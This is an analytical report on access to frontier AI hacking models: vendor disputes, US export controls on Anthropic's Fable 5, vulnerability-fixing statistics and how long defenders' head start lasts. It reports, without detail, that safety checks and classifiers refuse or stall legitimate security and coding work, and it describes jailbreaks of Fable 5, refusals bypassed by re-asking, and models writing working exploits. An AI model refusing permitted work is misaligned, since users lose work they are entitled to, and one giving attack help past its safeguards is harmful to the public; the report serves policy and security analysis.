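Cyber risk alone does not seem to explain OpenAI's treatment of Cursor, because OpenAI let AWS sell Astra a week after rating the model Critical. AWS may have had better controls than Cursor, but in its notice OpenAI neither compared the two companies' controls nor criticized Cursor's safeguards.

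Distrust easily explains the difference, since OpenAI's complaint concerned Musk's companies. Competition could also explain it, but only with a further assumption. Amazon develops its own models and coding tool, and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot, which also competes with Codex, offered OpenAI's models in July. If competition drove the decision, OpenAI must have considered SpaceX a more serious rival than Amazon or Microsoft, or had less to gain from selling to it. SpaceX's plan for Cursor makes that plausible.

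The choice of models also suggests that OpenAI was not worried only about hacking. It withheld every future model from Cursor, whatever the model's cyber rating, when it could have withheld Astra and kept supplying weaker new models. Leaving the existing models in place does fit a concern about danger, since OpenAI had rated its previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, only High. But OpenAI said it did this to give developers as much time as the contract allowed. A supplier convinced that SpaceX was about to distil its models might have wanted to end access sooner. The November extension is even harder to reconcile with an urgent fear of distillation, because OpenAI chose to continue when its own deadline arrived.

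Developers could also get around the cutoff. Constantin reported that they could use their own API keys inside Cursor at OpenAI's standard prices. Or they could install OpenAI's Codex extension, which runs OpenAI's coding agent inside Cursor and similar editors under the developer's OpenAI account.

Both routes let OpenAI deal with the user directly and bring it revenue, and the Codex extension also promotes OpenAI's product inside a competitor's. This evidence therefore fits both cyber risk and competition as explanations. Allowing users' own keys fits distrust of Cursor less well, because Cursor still sees the answers. OpenAI may have accepted that risk because fewer people would use their own keys, or because it was reluctant to tell its customers which editor to use. The extension is easier to reconcile with distrust because OpenAI's own software handles the exchange, although the resulting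 code still ends up in Cursor's editor.

The cyber risk had not fallen by December. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* had announced two new models in November, and InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated both Critical for cybersecurity. Sol costs a quarter as much as Astra, so Grok Build's customers gained a relatively cheap Critical model as well as an expensive one. If cyber risk was the obstacle in August, better safeguards must have removed that obstacle. OpenAI tightened its filters and extended its monitoring for these models, and it mentioned improved safeguards when it announced the deal, but it has not shown that those improvements led to the deal.

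The grounds for distrust also remained, since Musk still controlled SpaceX and the past conduct of Twitter and xAI had not changed. OpenAI obtained a new contract with stronger protections, perhaps backed by technical measures, as one would expect if it had doubted that SpaceX would respect the old terms. But if OpenAI doubted SpaceX's respect for contracts, it is odd that it accepted another contract as part of the remedy. Measures that OpenAI could enforce itself would explain this. The reference to technical progress may be to such measures, but the companies have not described any.

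According to the Crypto Briefing report, SpaceX had just put the Grok name on Cursor in December, and Grok 4.7 was the product's leading model. OpenAI still supplied its best models to Cursor, which is hard to explain by a simple wish to weaken a competitor. Commercial interests can favour a sale as well as a refusal, however. According to Clubic, TechCrunch speculated that OpenAI wanted the revenue from a popular coding tool before listing on the stock market, and that SpaceX wanted to protect a product for which it had just paid $60 billion. SpaceX might also have hoped to rent data centres to OpenAI. Anthropic reportedly pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing, which may have influenced Anthropic's decision to stay in Cursor.

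TechCrunch offered these ideas as guesses, and they remain unconfirmed. They also show why the commercial explanation is hard to test. If business interests can account for both the refusal and the reversal, neither event is much help in determining whether those interests were decisive.

Personal hostility also complicates the dispute. Musk co-founded OpenAI, left, and later sued it for $150 billion, accusing it of abandoning its nonprofit mission. A jury rejected the case in May because he had sued too late. OpenAI's managers could have both distrusted SpaceX for good reasons and welcomed a chance to inconvenience Musk, its owner.

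Cyber risk from resale is the weakest explanation by itself, because OpenAI sold Astra through AWS and withheld even future models that might be less dangerous. Distrust of SpaceX explains more of what happened and matches what OpenAI said. Astra may still have mattered by making a mistake more serious, since a supplier might accept a partner it doubts for a weaker model but not for a stronger one. The public evidence can't establish how much weight OpenAI gave to that or to competition, but the two contracts or OpenAI's internal discussions before 28 August could show this.

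### Anthropic and Windsurf

Anthropic had already withheld models from another coding tool, Windsurf, over its ownership. In 2025 Windsurf, a competitor of Cursor's, relied heavily on Claude. That May, news organisations reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. When Anthropic released its Claude 4 models later that month, it did not give Windsurf direct access to them. In early June, with less than five days' notice, it also cut most of the capacity it had been supplying to Windsurf for older Claude models.

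Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said at a TechCrunch event that it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said Anthropic was short of computing capacity and wanted to reserve it for long-term customers. Neither reason concerned hacking, and Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold at the time. It was also selling the same models to other coding tools.

As with Cursor, developers could still use the withheld models in the editor with their own API keys. But Anthropic removed most of the supply of existing models within days, whereas OpenAI gave Cursor 76 days' notice and then extended the deadline.

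The two cases also ended differently. Anthropic restored Windsurf's direct access to Claude after OpenAI's purchase of the company fell through in July 2025 and another start-up, Cognition, bought it instead. OpenAI resumed supplying Cursor while the rival still owned it, so the change of ownership alone cannot have made supply impossible.

The Windsurf case shows that a laboratory may withhold a model from a reseller for reasons unrelated to a capability threshold. The fact that OpenAI refused Cursor just as Astra was nearing such a threshold is therefore weak evidence that the threshold was the cause.

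## When a government helps to choose the recipients

In April 2026, Anthropic chose who would get Mythos Preview, and OpenAI did the same for GPT-5.4-Cyber. In June, the US government became involved in such choices. President Trump created a voluntary system for vetting powerful models, and his Commerce Secretary then barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its new flagship model to a small group of customers.

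### The executive order

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It requires federal agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Because the tests are classified, developers and resellers cannot look up the threshold.

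A participating developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" receive it, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

The Associated Press described this as vetting for up to 30 days before public release (*OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, Los Angeles Times). Under the order, however, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners. The public could wait longer, because Trump set no limit on how long the partners may have exclusive access. A draft from May had allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

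Trump also ruled out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence for new models. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, called the order voluntary in form but pointed to the extensive system it sets up for reviewing models before release. Little of that system existed in June, because the White House had given the agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design it.

The order doesn't mention resellers. A cloud platform could presumably be a trusted partner, but the order leaves open whether it could then offer the model to its own customers. Trump separately instructed the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. Many of these organisations depend on security vendors, so the government, too, has a reason to want some resellers to get early access.

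### How resellers lost Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. AWS sold Fable 5 from the first day, both on Bedrock and on a separate platform that Anthropic operates but AWS bills for (AWS, 2026).

Three days later Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, wrote to Anthropic. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that his letter placed both models under export controls, which applied everywhere outside the United States and to foreigners inside it. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the ban included the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

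The law firm Greenberg Traurig's analysis, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes the directive as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds. Anthropic had to comply with it, whereas the scheme Trump had announced ten days earlier was voluntary. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, draws the lesson that "what is offered voluntarily can also be commanded".

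The resellers whose cases are documented lost the model within hours. Anthropic asked AWS to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to an AWS notice reproduced in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). AWS posted the notice about four hours after Anthropic received Lutnick's letter. Anthropic probably could not have revoked access alone, because AWS runs the models on Bedrock. GitHub suspended Fable 5 in every version of Copilot the same day (GitHub, 2026).

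Cursor also complied with the suspension and stopped sending requests to Fable 5, but its customers could easily have believed they were still using the model. One customer, Paul_Harker, in *[Bug] I select Fable in new Agent but get Composer instead*, complained that he had chosen Fable 5 and received answers from another model, Composer 2.5. Cursor's support staff replied that Fable was unavailable and admitted that the menu still listed it without warning that another model would answer.

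On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026) puts the number at roughly 100 US organisations. Fortune (2026) noted that the government's letter did not mention any change for Fable 5. Restoring Mythos 5 first makes sense if officials were relying on trust in the recipients, because they could check 100 organisations by name but not the hundreds of millions of people to whom Anthropic had offered Fable.

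Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote publicly that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. His letter, which Reuters saw and DW described, listed commitments from Anthropic, including to detect and address security risks proactively.

Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own products on 1 July and promised to restore it on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as quickly as possible. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) describes the model working on AWS that same day.

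### A rule about foreigners, applied through a reseller

US export law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, called a "deemed export", even if that person is in the United States. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that a company might breach such a rule even if no foreign employee opens Claude, because one might use a sales platform, coding tool or automated agent that sends requests to Fable in the background. The firm advised companies to check for software that automatically adopts the newest model, and for suppliers that might still be routing requests to a suspended one.

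In the earlier example of a small firm whose assistant for accountants runs on Bedrock, neither AWS nor the firm normally needs to know the accountants' citizenship. Blocking connections from abroad would still let in a French accountant in Ohio and would wrongly exclude an American accountant in Paris. The safety identifiers that some resellers attach to requests do not show nationality.

To apply the rule fully, Anthropic would have had to make every reseller, and those resellers' business customers, check the citizenship of every end user. It would also have needed a way to confirm that they had done so. Anthropic couldn't check the nationality of its direct customers either, so it would have faced much the same choice even if it had sold Fable only directly.

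Supplying the model to a short list of approved organisations is far more practical, because each can check its own staff. This suits a power company that uses the model internally, but it suits a coding tool badly, because approving the tool's maker does not establish the nationality of its customers.

### The preview of GPT-5.6 Sol

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol and two cheaper models, Terra and Luna. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the government had asked it to begin with a small group of trusted partners. The Associated Press reported that there were about 20 and that OpenAI had not named any. Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026) reported on 8 July that a wider launch was close, and OpenAI released the models publicly the next day.

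It is unclear who chose the 20 customers. The Associated Press described them as approved by the Trump administration, while OpenAI said only that it had "shared" their participation with the government. Officials might have reviewed each name or just received a copy of the list. Neither account indicates whether they rejected anyone.

OpenAI offered the preview only through its own API and Codex, so customers could not get Sol from a cloud platform. One of the 20 might still have been a company that builds OpenAI's models into a product. Theo Browne, who runs one such company, the chatbot platform T3 Chat, wrote that he had used Sol and then lost access. His post doesn't show that T3 Chat was among the 20, or that its customers could use Sol.

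OpenAI also planned to offer a very fast version of Sol in July, running on Cerebras's systems. It planned to limit that version to selected customers at first because capacity was short. Limiting access to selected customers therefore does not prove that a security review led to the restriction, even when the model has just been through one.

OpenAI said that Sol did not reach Critical, the upper cyber threshold in its safety framework. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working exploit by itself. OpenAI's framework required safeguards for a model at this level, but not a government review or a limit of 20 customers.

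The government's grounds for its request are harder to identify, because the classified tests were still in development and officials published no other standard. Two separate tests now affected the release, so the government could consider a model too dangerous to sell widely even if it fell short of OpenAI's Critical rating. The NSA might also decide that a model OpenAI rates Critical isn't "covered", because the executive order doesn't tie that term to OpenAI's ratings. A reseller would need both results to predict when it will get the next model, but it can read only OpenAI's.

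OpenAI might still have staged the release without being asked, although probably to more than 20 customers. Its own stated reasons for a phased release were Sol's greater abilities and the limits of testing, which it acknowledged cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

### Whether the government should be involved

A laboratory earns money from releasing a model and also judges whether the release is safe. Officials don't have that conflict of interest, and they may have intelligence about attackers that no company has. They can also compare models from competing laboratories before any goes on sale.

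While objecting to the June directive, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company promised to give designated officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, assign technical staff to work with government testers, and notify officials of significant jailbreaks.

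OpenAI accepted the preview of Sol but argued that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from ordinary users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. In April it had criticised limiting access to small groups of approved partners for similar reasons. The June preview had a broader effect because it held back three whole models, including the cheap ones, even from people who wanted them for work unrelated to hacking. OpenAI presented its cooperation as the quickest way to a general release, which came after 13 days.

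Other critics objected to the lack of rules. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who co-wrote a bill to regulate AI, complained that the administration was deciding "company by company" who got new models. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) quotes her as saying, "No law. No process. No oversight." RUSI accepts that there are reasonable arguments for tiered access, but asks who sets the tiers, by what published criteria, and how a rejected organisation can appeal. The order offers a rejected reseller little help, since Trump specified that it creates no rights enforceable against the government in court.

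RUSI argues that the suspension of Fable showed customers outside the United States that they could lose a frontier model overnight if the US government chose. It expects some countries to put more effort into their own models or to rely more on models that anyone can download, which no government can switch off in this way.

### The evidence against Fable 5

The directive followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and resells its models. They had got past Fable's safeguards and made it identify several software flaws. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

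Anthropic replied that the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its problems. It repeated the test on weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and they found the same flaws. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook now at the AI security company Corridor, reached a similar conclusion. He had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those of other public models. He told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the government's action. Nobody had polled the industry to support such a sweeping claim, but the Associated Press also reported criticism from a broad group of cybersecurity experts.

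No official seems to have answered Stamos directly. The closest thing to a reply came earlier, when an unnamed official told Axios that other models didn't pose the same risk because they weren't as capable as Mythos, according to The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5*. The same account says some in the government suspected that a group linked to China had already used Amazon's method, but doesn't make clear what evidence supported this. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Anthropic's statement doesn't mention this request. It says that the government's letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence.

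Stamos and the official were partly arguing about different things. Stamos was judging what Fable had done in Amazon's test, which weaker models could also do, while the official was worried about what Fable might do for someone who got further past its safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute had better evidence for that worry. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the institute's testers needed only a few hours to get harmful answers to single questions. After two more days, they could sometimes get Fable to carry out several steps of an attack. They called this "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden help. Anthropic maintained that nobody had found one.

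On the public evidence, Stamos was right about the Amazon test, and the British results justified more testing and perhaps a delay, but they are weak grounds for cutting off every customer within hours. According to Anthropic, the government's testing centre later agreed that Fable's safeguards had been extraordinarily strong even before the suspension. Officials may have had secret evidence that would change this assessment, but they have not released any.

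To satisfy the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming, so users of coding tools bear much of the inconvenience.

Anthropic has since begun work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all of which resell Claude, on a common way to rate jailbreaks. The draft has four criteria: how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's method would score low on the first if Anthropic's tests are right, but perhaps high on ease of use, since it needed little more than an ordinary request. If the companies combine the ratings into a single score, the same jailbreak could look trivial or urgent depending on how they weight each criterion.

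### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to assess and reduce the serious risks these models create, but it does not require them to release models in stages. The EU's code of practice, which laboratories can follow to show that they comply, gives staged access as an example of a suitable measure. A laboratory might start with vetted API users and add others as it learns from monitoring. It may choose different safeguards if those reduce the risk enough.

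The Act gives resellers a right to information rather than to the model. A laboratory must provide documentation to companies that intend to build its model into their own AI systems, so that they understand what the model can and cannot do. This requirement plainly covers the maker of a coding tool, but it applies less clearly to a routing service that only forwards requests.

European officials can also intervene. RUSI points to Articles 91 and 92, which let the EU's AI Office demand documents, evaluate a model and appoint independent experts. Under Article 93, the European Commission can ask a laboratory to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it for refusing. A European decision could therefore take a model away from resellers, as the American directive did, but under published powers and procedures. The Commission's power to enforce these rules was not due to begin until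 August 2026, after the events of June.

RUSI also finds weaknesses in the European approach. Laboratories are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. The code calls for laboratories to give outside evaluators "appropriate access" but does not define the term.

In the United States, state laws on frontier AI deal mainly with disclosure. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety policies and report serious incidents. California's law, in force since January 2026, has similar requirements. It also requires developers to publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model that states any general restrictions on its use. Because supplying a model to a third party counts as deployment under that law, a preview for 20 customers could trigger this duty before the public release.

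California also requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and can fine them if they don't. A laboratory that promised in its framework to vet every reseller of a dangerous model would be legally bound to do it. OpenAI promises only to consider its distribution strategy, which it could do while still supplying almost any reseller.

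## What staged access achieves and where it fails

Laboratories stage access partly to give defenders a head start on attackers, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) calls "preparation time". Finding a flaw early protects people only once somebody has written a fix, released it and installed it on the affected machines, and each step uses up some of that time.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

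Anthropic reported on 22 May 2026 that Project Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, but it gave no total for how many they had fixed. It explained that describing the partners' findings in full would put users at risk. That is a good reason to withhold details, but a weak reason to withhold a count.

Mozilla reported that it found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, an ordinary commercial model. This is the best evidence that the restricted model let defenders do something they couldn't do before, although Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time.

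Anthropic also scans open-source software itself and reports what it finds to the maintainers. In May, Coopersmith (2026) relayed the first public totals in a post to a security mailing list, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Anthropic (2026) had updated the totals by November. The table shows them alongside other published results.

| Software and model | Date | Flaws | Fixed | Share fixed |
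|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 150, Mythos Preview | By May | 271 found | 271 | 100% |
| Open-source projects, Claude models | 22 May | 1,596 reported | 97 | 6% |
| Open-source projects, Claude models | 2 November | 5,087 reported | 629 | 12% |
| Linux kernel, an OpenAI security model | October, after 10 days | 948 found, with working exploits | 61 | 6% |
| Firefox, GPT-6 Cyber | November | 81 found, all high-severity | 81 | 100% |

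The share of reported open-source flaws with a fix doubled between May and November, but the number without one tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Anthropic had collected 37,966 possible flaws by November, and outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them.

OpenAI's Linux result comes from a single automated run, described in its *A thousand fewer paths to root*. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026), the system found 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours and reproduced 1,724 of them. It then wrote exploits for 948 that would give an ordinary user full control of the machine, at about $1,279 each. Ten days is too short to judge the maintainers' response, and fixes for a further 43 flaws were already in preparation. The second Firefox result comes from ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands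 of Linux kernel*.

The laboratories supplied nearly all of these figures themselves. The main outside check comes from Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, who compared Anthropic's totals with its public ledger of individual findings. In September he counted 202 fixed entries, while Anthropic claimed 421 (Garrity, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). By November he counted 217, while Anthropic claimed 629 (Infosecurity Magazine, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, 2026). Delays in recording fixes may explain part of the gap, since Anthropic had been updating the ledger in occasional batches. Garrity relied on Anthropic's own records, so he could show that they disagreed but not which total was right.

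He also found that 1,654 of the ledger's 7,349 entries were duplicates and that Anthropic had withdrawn another 419. Anthropic says 94.2% of the findings its reviewers checked were valid, but it counts a real flaw as valid even if someone else had already reported it. The percentage therefore overstates how often the model finds new flaws. The models also exaggerated severity. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

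Maintainers have to spend time checking a report even when it is wrong. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. By 6 November he had analysed 34 of them, found that 19 were not vulnerabilities, and confirmed six, all of low severity.

Companies seem to fix flaws faster when the code is their own. Claude Security customers used Claude Opus 4.7, which was not a restricted model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in the three weeks after Anthropic released the product. Open-source maintainers are often volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. The shortage of people to write fixes predates Mythos Preview. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches Daybreak for AI-Powered Vulnerability Detection and Patch Validation* (2026) reported that HackerOne, which runs programs that pay people to find flaws, had paused one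 in March because flaws were being found faster than maintainers could deal with them.

A better measure of success would be whether attackers exploit fewer flaws, but the evidence on this conflicts. In an interview with Open Source Security (2026), Garrity said the number of exploited flaws had not grown year over year in the first half of 2026, although the number of reported flaws had risen sharply. Google's figures from October, relayed by ITPro, show that both numbers have risen steeply since January. The two sources compare different periods, and neither isolates the effect of staged access.

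Attackers would probably never have used most of the flaws that these programmes fix. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) noted that of roughly 95,000 flaws catalogued in 2026, only about 200 were on the US government's list of flaws known to be exploited. But that ratio reflects a time when writing an exploit took scarce human skill, and it may rise as models make exploits easier to write.

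### How long the lead lasts

Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best of these models 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones in July 2026. Through most of 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as attacking a website or finding a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on them as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. The higher figure comes from longer simulated attacks, including a 32-step break-in to a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in these as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the longer attacks as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them and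 the simulated networks had no defenders.

Open models were also cheaper. One long run cost about $85 with either Claude model and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, sometimes refused AISI's shorter tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

If the same lag applied to the restricted models, open models would have matched Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, and would match Astra between January and April 2027. AISI warns against this kind of projection. It compared open models with closed ones released in February or earlier, before the large jump in ability that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April. A later test by AISI and its US counterpart suggests that open models may take longer to make that jump. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was the strongest open-weight model yet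 at hacking but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. Kimi K3 also helped write exploits without refusing.

Attackers do not have to wait for open models to catch up, though. RUSI cites a late-2025 case, reported by Anthropic, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group combined a commercially available model with its own software to automate most of an operation against about 30 targets. The lag between closed and open models is therefore an estimate of how long it will take for today's best hacking abilities to become available without controls, and attacks that need less ability can start sooner.

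### How much of the head start is left after a fix

The time left over is the lag minus the time it takes to find a flaw, write a fix, release it and install it. Published figures allow a rough estimate of this time for a single flaw, assuming a defender starts looking on the day the restricted model becomes available.

- **Finding and confirming:** OpenAI's Linux run took 10 days, including the human analysis.
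- **Writing the fix:** Anthropic reported an average of two weeks for serious flaws found by Mythos Preview. The usual deadline before a finder publishes a flaw is 90 days, which serves as the slow case.
- **Releasing the fix:** Some companies release fixes on fixed dates. Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) reported that Oracle was moving from quarterly to monthly releases. On average, a finished fix would wait about 45 days under the old schedule and 15 under the new one.
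- **Installing it:** By convention, finders wait about 45 days after a fix appears before they publish details, to give users time to update. In November the US government gave federal agencies three days to fix a flaw in OpenSSH, a remote login tool, that attackers were already exploiting.

| Days | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find and confirm | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Write the fix | 14 | 14 | 90 |
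| Wait for release | 0 | 15 | 45 |
| Install | 3 | 45 | 45 |
| **Total** | **27** | **84** | **190** |
| Left if open models follow in 4 months (122 days) | 95 | 38 | None (68 days late) |
| Left if open models follow in 7 months (213 days) | 186 | 129 | 23 |

In the middle case, a defender finishes with five to 18 weeks to spare. That margin makes the head start worth having, but a slow maintainer or a quarterly release schedule could use up all of it.

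Several of these inputs are probably optimistic. When Anthropic gave its two-week average, maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws it had reported, so the average presumably reflects the ones that were quick to fix. The 45 days for installation is a convention, and many machines go without updates for much longer. Administrators also have reasons to test an update before installing it. Microsoft's April update, for instance, could make some servers restart repeatedly.

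The estimate also leaves out the backlog of unfixed flaws. Between 22 May and 2 November, Anthropic reported about 21 open-source flaws a day and learned of about three fixes a day. At three fixes a day, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the existing backlog. The true figure should be lower, because some reports are wrong or trivial and Anthropic misses some fixes. Maintainers may also be speeding up. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, wrote on 8 November that fixes were now coming in faster than new reports, which he thought "sounds lovely if true". While there is a backlog, the benefit of early access depends heavily on whether maintainers fix the most dangerous flaws first. OpenAI tried to help them do this by reporting its most serious Linux findings early.

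A fix can help attackers, because comparing the old code with the new reveals the flaw. According to The Hacker News, the security researcher Himanshu Anand wrote on his blog that AI could turn a fix into a working exploit in 30 minutes. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reported that Google had found at least one attacker doing this with no human involved. In the middle case, users take 45 days to install the fix after its release, and an attacker may not need a frontier model during that time. The head start mainly protects users during the first 39 days, while the flaw is still secret. After that, they are safe only if they update quickly.

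Someone else may also discover the flaw during those first 39 days. The OpenSSH team has several times seen a second researcher independently find a flaw that AI tools had already identified. In a more serious case, suspected Chinese spies exploited a flaw in vCenter, VMware's server management software, for more than two months before a fix existed.

### Rivals and leaks

Anthropic could not stop a competitor from selling a model similar to Mythos Preview by withholding its own from the public. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's full simulated attacks. OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 for general use, with ordinary safeguards, within weeks of Anthropic's announcement.

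Anthropic could reply that a rival's model is much less useful to an attacker if it refuses to attack, and OpenAI did reserve the more permissive versions of GPT-5.5 for vetted users. This is fair as long as every laboratory with a comparable model has good safeguards. If one does not, attackers can use its model, and the other laboratories' caution delays them only a little.

Withholding a model from a single reseller does even less to delay attackers. While OpenAI kept Astra from Cursor, anyone could pay for Astra through ChatGPT or AWS, and Cursor's own customers could choose models from Anthropic and Google. The refusal could have reduced misuse only if attackers preferred Cursor because OpenAI would see less of what they did there. That might be worth preventing, but doing so would help OpenAI supervise its customers, not give defenders more time.

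Unauthorised users can also get around access restrictions. A small group that communicated through a private channel on Discord, a chat service, gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. Fortune (2026), relying on Bloomberg, reported that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's online location using information hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. It had used the model continuously and still had access about two weeks later.

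Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments" and had found no evidence that its core systems were affected. Bloomberg reported that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks. The damage seems to have been small, and Anthropic could still shut the group out because it had no copy of the model. But the group got in without defeating any of the model's safeguards. Vetting 50 organisations offers limited protection if their contractors, or the laboratory's own, can also reach the model. Each reseller that hosts a restricted model adds more people who can reach it.

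Knowledge of unrepaired flaws can leak as well. Calif, a security research firm, used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes two months of work with maintainers and security companies to fix it and a second flaw. Wiz, a security company, had found both flaws independently. The details leaked before the planned announcement, and PHP had to release its fix early, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) of 20 November. Calif had the same problem that month with a flaw in Java, but Oracle and the OpenJDK project released fixes the same afternoon, so users got a fix without advance warning.

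### Defenders outside the programmes

Smaller defenders without a restricted model still benefit when the maintainers of widely used software have one, but only if they install the fixes. These defenders also have the fewest staff to install them. Hackaday reported that Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 flaws in November, compared with an average of about 100 a month in 2025. Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system, now lets paying customers install AI-written fixes before its engineers have finished testing them. Customers get the fixes sooner but have to discover any faults themselves.

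An organisation needs a capable model of its own to inspect code that nobody else will. Anthropic quadrupled the number of Project Glasswing members within two months, and OpenAI's *Daybreak* offers defenders $1 billion in credits, a hundred times what OpenAI set aside in February. Credits pay for the model but not for the people who must judge its findings. Defenders who cannot get a restricted model can use open ones instead. TechSpot (2026) reported that GLM-5.3, the successor to the model AISI tested, had helped uncover more than 1,000 critical flaws in open-source projects. So although open models shorten the head start, they also help some of the defenders whom the restricted programmes exclude.

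RUSI is also concerned that attention to frontier models may draw effort away from basic measures such as secure logins, resistance to phishing and checks on software suppliers. Anthropic similarly advises network defenders to use stricter default settings, a second login step and thorough activity logs, because these help even when a fix arrives late. Defenders can take all of these measures without early access to a model.

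Even defenders with access to a frontier model may find that it stops working when they need it. OpenAI warned before Astra's release that its safety checks might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security and long tasks with no obvious connection to hacking. It expected these interruptions to be more common at launch than it ultimately intended, but did not estimate how often they would occur. Anthropic likewise expected Fable 5 to hand some legitimate security work to a weaker model. Hugging Face encountered refusals of legitimate security work while it was under attack.

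Verified access removes many of these refusals, but even Anthropic's quickest tier has a two-day target for decisions, so organisations need to apply before an emergency.

### Power over the security market

Security companies have traditionally competed on talent, data and infrastructure. Axios argues that they now also compete on access to models, which makes the laboratories "kingmakers". If one vendor can scan its customers' code with Mythos 5 and its rival cannot, the first may win business even if its staff are no better.

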